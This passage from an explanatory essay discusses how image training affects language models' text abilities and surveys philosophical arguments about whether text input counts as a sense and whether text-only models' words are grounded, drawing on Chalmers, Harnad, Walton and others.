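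Other results also count against this interpretation. The text-only Qwen2.5-7B already depended on such a direction. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction also impaired a non-spatial task, tracking each object's colour through repeated repainting. With three repaintings, accuracy fell from 100% to 79.3%, and with twelve it fell from 96.0% to 44.0%. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the removal lowered recall of described colours and materials from 100% to 29%, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost only 4 points on the same task.

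A mental picture should also encode where things are. A full-width probe predicted whether the navigation instructions ended ahead of or behind the starting point with 83% to 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. But the direction whose removal caused the damage contained little of this information. In most models the probe also worked best at the first layer, which suggests that it relied partly on the wording of the instructions.

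### Text abilities that decline

Image training can also make a language model worse at text. It adjusts the same weights that the model uses for mathematics and general knowledge, and training on captions does little to preserve those abilities. Qin and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed, with more studies finding losses than gains. Molmo, for instance, did worse on text-only tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, than the Qwen model it started from. FLAVA, however, gained around 8 points on a set of language tasks, though only after further training on those tasks.

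Multimodal training can improve some of a model's abilities and weaken others. Buzeta and colleagues cite work by Ratzlaff and others in which image training improved common-sense reasoning but made some LLaVA-style models worse at mathematics. They also cite a study by Dai and others in which language understanding, mathematics and programming all improved. A gain on one text-only test, such as finding a city in a long list, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its other abilities.

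Developers can limit forgetting by mixing text-only examples into the image training. A change to the weights that harms the model's handling of text then increases the training loss, so training tends to correct it. The small transformers in the binding study went through a training stage with 80% text and 20% images, and kept binding by content when they returned to text. However, that experiment did not measure how much they would have forgotten without the text, and a mixture can only protect abilities that its text examples exercise.

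A stricter remedy is to freeze the language model's weights, which the developers of Llama 3 argued for, according to Qin and colleagues. Freezing prevents training from either damaging or improving the text abilities stored in those weights. In both Llama pairs, the model trained on images nevertheless did better on the category questions than its text-only counterpart. The image-trained models have 11 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion in the text-only ones. If the developers kept the language model's weights frozen, the gain must come from the added layers or from some other difference between the released versions.

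## Whether text input counts as a sense

Until developers connect an image encoder, a language model has no camera behind its input, only text. Some philosophers and scientists conclude from this that it cannot think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) sets out their argument in three lines:

- Language models lack sensory capacities.
- Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
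- So language models lack genuine thought.

The argument owes much to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 posed the *symbol grounding problem* of how the symbols in a computer program come to mean anything. He compared a program whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more Chinese. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* repeats the comparison. Harnad argued that symbols need a causal connection to the world through the senses, as the word "red" has through our seeing red things.

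In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models, which Lyre (2024) retells in *Understanding AI*. Two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their messages very accurately, but it knows nothing of the world above the surface. Bender and Koller claim that the octopus could imitate one of the speakers without ever understanding what the words mean.

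The argument mixes three questions that can have different answers:

- Is receiving text a kind of sensing?
- Can text ground meaning, so that a model's word "river" is about rivers?
- Does thought need senses or grounding at all?

Someone could hold that a model refers to rivers without sensing anything, or that it senses text but knows nothing about rivers.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers mainly attacks the premise that thought requires senses. He asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses, or even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar being, a man created fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. The man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has eyes and could use them.

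Chalmers gives the example of an AI system without any input that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a system, and he holds that what we can conceive of is possible unless something rules it out. He then considers theories that might rule it out, such as the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, or that all thought involves the body. In each case he finds good evidence that this is true of some thought but little evidence that it is true of all thought. The concept "two", for example, probably doesn't need the senses, even if "red" does.

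Chalmers's conceivability arguments shift the burden of proof to those who hold that thinking requires senses, but they do little more. Conceivability is weak evidence about what thinking requires, and Chalmers himself calls the arguments far from conclusive. He also says they don't show that any existing language model thinks.

A pure thinker could not fully possess concepts such as red, painful and loud, and it arguably could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to him. If it receives sentences like "Obama is from Hawaii", it has a causal connection to Obama through the people who wrote them, and Chalmers thinks it could then think about him. Its concept of red would still be partial. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that models match human word ratings worst when the ratings concern the senses and movement.

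### Input, experience and analogue representation

The other premise, that language models lack senses, depends on what a sense is. Chalmers finds three elements in the ordinary notion: senses bring in information from outside, involve sensory experience, and involve analogue or iconic representation. A column of mercury is an analogue representation because its height varies with the temperature. A picture is iconic because its parts correspond to parts of the scene.

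| Strand | Text | Image file |
|---|---|---|
| Input from outside | Yes | Yes |
| Sensory experience | Unknown | Unknown |
| Analogue or iconic representation | Not in the tokens | The stored numbers are digital, but their layout follows the scene |

Chalmers stipulates that any one strand of sensing is enough, so text input counts as a sense because it comes from outside the system. He chose this broad definition to be fair to his opponents, since it makes their claim that thought requires sensing easier to defend. The definition is too broad for deciding whether text is a sense, because it would also give a pocket calculator a sense, since pressing its keys is input from outside.

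If a sense requires experience, it is much harder to say whether text, or any other model input, counts as one. There is no accepted test for whether a language model has experiences, with or without an image encoder.

The analogue strand separates text from images less sharply than one might expect. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255, so it is as digital as a text file. But an image also has spatial layout. In a photograph of a river, neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of the river, whereas no part of the sentence "The river broke its lower bank" has the shape of a bank.

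A model can also build something close to an analogue representation from discrete tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line, it places similar character counts near each other on a curve. So if analogue representation counts at any stage of processing, text input can lead to it. But this curve represents a property of the text, not of the world the text describes.

### Criteria for telling senses apart

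The philosopher H. P. Grice asked in 1962 how we would recognise a new sense. *On the Nature of the Senses* (Gray, 2012) lists the four criteria he suggested: the objects a sense makes us aware of, the character of the experience, the physical stimulus, and the organ. The entries for sight in this table follow *Taxonomising the Senses* (Macpherson, 2011).

| Criterion | Human sight | Text entering a language model |
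|---|---|---|
| Objects | Colour, and shape and movement at a distance | The text itself and, through it, any subject |
| Experience | Visual experiences | Unknown |
| Stimulus | Electromagnetic waves | Token numbers, stored as electrical states |
| Organ | Eyes, particularly the retina | At most, the tokeniser and embedding matrix |

Aristotle thought that each sense has an object that only it can detect, such as colour for sight and sound for hearing. Text input fits this criterion poorly. It can carry information about colours, sounds and grain prices, but the only thing it presents directly is text.

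Under the stimulus criterion, the answer depends on where the system begins. Inside the computer, images and text are both stored electrical states, so the stimulus doesn't distinguish them. If we count the camera as part of the system, the stimulus for images is light. Text has no comparable stimulus, because the same sentence can arrive as ink on paper, raised dots or a radio signal.

Text input would not count as a sense under Brian Keeley's definition, which Gray discusses. Keeley requires an organ with a history of guiding behaviour in response to one physical class of energy. But Gray shows that the class of energy does not reliably distinguish one sense from another. A pit viper's eyes and the infrared-detecting pits below them both respond to electromagnetic radiation, yet the scientists who study these snakes count them as two senses.

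Grice's criteria can also conflict. When a bat finds moths by their echoes, the stimulus and the organ suggest hearing, but the ability to locate solid objects at a distance resembles sight. Macpherson therefore recommends using all the criteria together, as dimensions of a space of possible senses. Text input would lie far from any human sense in this space. But placing it there assumes that it is a sense, and Grice's criteria mainly distinguish one sense from another.

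Matthen's *The Individuation of the Senses* gives two conditions for something to count as a sense. It must have transducers, which convert energy from the environment into signals, and processing dedicated to extracting information from those signals. It must also belong to a group of faculties whose information the organism combines when it acts, forms beliefs and learns.

If a sense must have transducers, then what psychologists call the number sense doesn't qualify. People can quickly estimate how many flashes or beeps there were, but the body has no transducers for number, so the estimate relies on what sight and hearing supply. Text input looks similar. If someone writes that the river has flooded, the transducers that responded to the river were in the writer's eyes. The keyboard has switches that convert pressure into signals, but they respond to the writer's fingers rather than to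 the river.

Taken literally, Matthen's other condition can't be met by a text-only model, which has no other kind of input to combine with text. But the condition also seems to imply that an animal with only one sense has no senses, which is hard to accept. The model's lack of transducers is a better reason to say that text input is not a sense.

### Text as a source of perceptual signal

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, makes the best case for treating text more like light. He describes perception as a relation between an agent and its environment that begins when the agent is receptive to a source of signal, such as light waves, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. These count as sources because an agent that responds to their properties can perceive the world through them after further processing.

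Yetman then argues that text written by people carries enough information about the world to be such a source for a suitably receptive agent, and that recent language models are agents of this kind. He concludes that symbol grounding does not require several modalities.

He does not conclude that language models perceive. Receptivity belongs to the earliest stages of perceptual processing, and a system could have it without meeting the other requirements for perception. For example, the retina of a patient under anaesthetic still responds to light, but the patient doesn't see the light.

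Models trained on text recover which colours look alike and many attributes of everyday objects, which is good evidence that text carries enough information for many purposes. But carrying information isn't enough for grounding. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall without meaning anything to the tree. Showing that a model's internal states are grounded requires explaining why a state is about rivers when it also carries information about writers, spelling and web pages.

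Text also differs from light in how it comes to carry information. Unlike the light from a flooded field, which depends on the field itself, a sentence about the field depends on what the writer believed the field was like.

### Photographs, descriptions and river gauges

Kendall Walton argued in 1984 that we literally see people when we look at photographs of them. *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, which rejects that conclusion, reports two of his reasons. First, a photograph depends on the scene, so if your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would look different. Second, that dependence doesn't run through anyone's mental state, whereas a realistic painting depends on the scene, if at all, only through what the painter believed and intended.

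In simplified form, where $s$ is the scene and $b(s)$ is what someone believes about it:

$$\text{photograph} = f(s), \qquad \text{description} = g(b(s))$$

Suppose a woman by the flooded river mistakes a floating log for a cow. Her letter will mention a cow, but her photograph will show a log, whatever she believed when she took it. We can accept this difference between letters and photographs without accepting that anyone literally sees the log in the photograph.

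Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, describes handmade pictures as giving knowledge roughly as a reliable informant does, and photographs as giving it roughly as perception does. By that standard, most of what a language model trains on is testimony, which can be accurate and very detailed but reports what someone else perceived.

Not all text is testimony, however. A river gauge can write "14:05, level 3.42 m" to a file. If the water had been higher, the number would have been higher, and no one needed to form a belief about the water level. Not all images depend directly on a scene, either.

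| | Depends directly on the scene | Depends on someone's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Log of a river gauge | Letter from a witness |
| Image | Photograph | Painting |

Walton's distinction therefore depends on how the record was produced, and a text-only model can receive either kind. The water determines what the gauge records on a particular afternoon, even though people calibrated the gauge and chose its units. Those choices determine how the record depends on the water, just as the design of a camera's lens and the way it records colour determine how a photograph depends on the scene.

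According to *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022), Walton responded to the case of machine-written descriptions by suggesting that seeing and reading lead to different mistakes. In a verbal description, we easily confuse a house with a horse or a hearse because the words look alike, but when we look at things directly or in pictures, we confuse things that themselves look alike. The gauge's log is prone to the same kind of mistake as a verbal description. One wrong character can turn 3.42 into 8.42, while a sticking float would more likely put the reading off by a few centimetres.

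This test works less well for language models than for human readers. A model receives "house" and "horse" as unrelated integers, so it isn't particularly likely to mix them up. Its errors can instead reflect real resemblance, as when GPT-3 chose the wrong name for a colour and often picked the name of a similar one. Digital images can also contain errors unrelated to appearance. Changing one bit of a stored brightness value can shift it by 128 steps out of 255, although this damages only one pixel in an uncompressed file.

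An AI agent that works on a computer receives a lot of text like the gauge's. If it tries to open a missing file, the error message depends on the state of the disk, and the agent can create the file and try again. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that this kind of interaction can ground an agent's symbols without a body. They imagine an agent that earns money online by selling code, tracks which methods bring in the most, and adjusts what it does.

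The agent gets feedback, unlike the octopus, which can only listen while it is learning to predict. But this feedback doesn't settle whether the agent senses anything. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that can sense and interact with an environment, so they assume that digital input is sensing without arguing for it.

### Text read in training and text received in use

A language model receives text during training, when the text changes the model's weights, and during use, when it changes only the model's internal state. The case for counting text input as a sense differs greatly between the two.

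According to Matthen, a sense must at least monitor the current state of the surroundings so that an organism can respond to it. Training text does not do this. A newspaper report of an old flood may have slightly adjusted a model's weights, but when someone runs the model years later, it is not responding to that flood. In *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, Moon similarly proposes that literal seeing has to happen in real time.

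A gauge reading that arrives in the prompt a second after the measurement satisfies both requirements. If any text input should count as sensing, it is probably text like this, which an instrument writes about the present and the model receives while it can still act on it. If a user writes "the river is rising," the information is just as current, but it is testimony rather than a measurement.

The gauge reading would be useless to the model without training, which connected "3.42 m" with high water and flooded fields. Training text is therefore more important for grounding than for sensing. A person who reads the gauge also relies on earlier learning, although much of it came through the senses.

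Text that the model writes for itself belongs in neither group. When Wang and colleagues asked a text-only model to imagine seeing what a caption described, its vectors moved closer to those of an image encoder. The model had received no visual evidence, so the result is more like imagining than sensing.

### Whether models borrow their grounding from writers

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's states can be about the world without anyone interpreting them. They separate *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, from other kinds of grounding, and claim that only referential grounding is essential for a state to be about the world. On this view, a model could refer to rivers without knowing what cold water feels like.

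They derive two conditions for reference from teleosemantics, a group of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. In a typical version, a state in a frog's brain represents flies because it carries information about flies and because evolution preserved it for doing so. Training could play the role of evolution in a language model. If a pattern in the model's internal state carries information about rivers, and training strengthened it because that information improved predictions, then its function is arguably to track rivers.

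It is hard to say which function training gave the pattern. Training rewards correct next-token predictions, so one could also say that the pattern's function is to track the word "river" and its neighbours. A defender can reply that evolution rewards only survival and reproduction, yet we still say that the frog's state is about flies. This reply is reasonable, but the frog catches actual flies, while a text-only model can succeed in training without interacting with a river.

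Chalmers relies on a different connection to the world, through the community of speakers. The word "Obama" appears in a model's training text partly because of Obama himself, as it does in the newspapers from which most people learned about him. Chalmers illustrates this with a version of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ instead of H₂O. Two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, could process the same sentences about "water", but one would refer to H₂O and the other to XYZ because their sentences come from different planets. He sees no obvious reason why the same could not be true of language models, if they can refer at all.

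Lyre also accepts an indirect connection and treats grounding as a matter of degree. He finds that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. In his view, the strongest evidence for their grounding is that they develop models of the world.

Harnad rejects the view that text input counts as a sense, though he doesn't deny that text connects a model to the world through people. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) calls verbal grounding parasitic on direct grounding through the senses and action. People can learn a new word from a definition, but only because they learned some of the words in the definition by dealing with the things themselves. A language model has learned no words that way. Its fluency comes from an enormous number of texts by people who have, and Harnad describes this as cheating in *Category Learning, Turing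 Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025).

Harnad's standard is also hard for a vision-language model to meet, because it requires the ability to act on and interact with the things that words refer to, as a robot might. LLaVA can take photographs of rivers as input, but it has no way to interact with a river.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a formal route. They argue that language models get around the grounding problem instead of solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare what a model's output implies with what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable content. If $h$ is the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out, the output is sound when

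$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Each $P$ is a set of propositions. If reliable reports support only the claims that the bank broke and that the field flooded, an output that states just the first claim is sound. Adding that a cow drowned would make the output unsound, even if a cow did drown.

The formula doesn't show that direct experience is necessary. Floridi and colleagues' diagram has an arrow from people to the world for direct experience, but the human side of the comparison doesn't use it. Instead, the person consults content and interprets it, as the model's user does with the output. The claim that people ground the content and models only exploit it comes from their philosophical argument, not from the mathematics. The claim also fits some text better than other text. For example, nobody had grounded this afternoon's gauge reading before the model received it,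 although people did give the unit "m" its meaning.

Both sides accept that a text-only model's word "river" is connected to rivers mainly through people. They disagree about whether that connection is enough when the model has no direct one. Reference seems easier to attribute to the model than understanding, since people often refer to things they know only from others. A person can use the word "elm" correctly without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other people can. It is much less clear that a system could rely on other people in this way for every word and still understand the words.

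### An image file written out as text

The distinction between text and images becomes harder to maintain if someone converts an image file into text. Chalmers points out that text-only and multimodal models both process sequences of binary numbers. A program can write out every pixel value of a photograph as digits, and a powerful text-only model might process the result about as well as a multimodal model processes the image. Yet it seems natural to say that only the multimodal model could have sensory representations. Why should such a small difference in format matter so much? He considers three answers:

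- Neither kind of model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts.
- Text-only models can have them too, at least when they process a suitable textual version of an image.
- Only multimodal models can have them, because text and images play different functional roles in these models.

Chalmers leaves open whether text-only models can have senses, but leans towards saying they can. He thinks we might count it as a sort of sensing if a model handles the text version of an image well enough. Anthropic found that the same feature responds to eyes in drawing code and in prose, which gives this view some support. However, the code listed shapes rather than pixels, and the models in that study also accept images.

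Current vision-language models process images and text less similarly than the puzzle implies. Most first pass an image through a separate encoder. Inside the language model, image vectors often remain in a different region from text vectors, and Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the components that process a picture and those that process the equivalent list of words. These differences favour the answer based on functional roles, at least for existing models. They don't show that image vectors are sensory in any richer sense. A model without an encoder, such as Fuyu-8B, would be a harder case.

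Writing out an image as text is also a large change in practice. LLaVA-1.5 receives a photograph resized to 336 by 336 pixels, which contains 338,688 colour values. If each value and each space between values took one token, the text version would have about 677,000 tokens, compared with the 576 visual tokens the model normally uses. The text would contain everything in the resized photograph, but a model would have to work out from the sequence alone which pixels lie above one another.

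Chalmers also makes a testable prediction. A text-only model and a multimodal model should do about equally well on text tasks if both are powerful enough, have similar architectures and sizes, and train on the same information, with the text-only model receiving the images as text. He compares this to the philosophical example of Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she gains an experience and a concept, but if she is an ideal reasoner, she may not be able to answer any question that she couldn't answer before.

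As evidence, he notes that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 got equal or very similar results on most standardised exams. This is consistent with his prediction but doesn't test it, because the multimodal version received additional information in its images. Law school exams are also unlikely to show much about what images contribute.

Later results on format are mixed. GPT-5.2 did about equally well on typed questions and images of the same questions, as Chalmers would expect of a strong model. Qwen3-VL-8B lost most of its accuracy when maths problems were shown as images, but regained it after further training taught it to respond to images with the same reasoning it used for typed text. These comparisons use images of words and change the format when a model is in use, whereas the prediction is about scenes written as text and what a model learns in training.

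The binding study by Buzeta and colleagues comes closer. They trained small transformers on the same kind of facts, pairs of colours and shapes, first as words and then as pictures. Training on pictures changed how the models connected the pairs, even when they were later given text. This suggests that format can influence which method a model learns when the facts are nearly the same. But the training runs also differed in other ways, and a 12-layer model trained on one artificial task is not what Chalmers means by a powerful model.

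That condition makes the prediction hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a failing model is not powerful enough. A fair test would set the model sizes in advance, give one model images through an encoder and the other a lossless text version of the same images, and check whether any difference on text questions shrinks as both models grow. No published study appears to have done this. Equal scores would support the prediction but would not decide between the three answers, because Chalmers allows that two models could perform equally well while only one has sensory experience.
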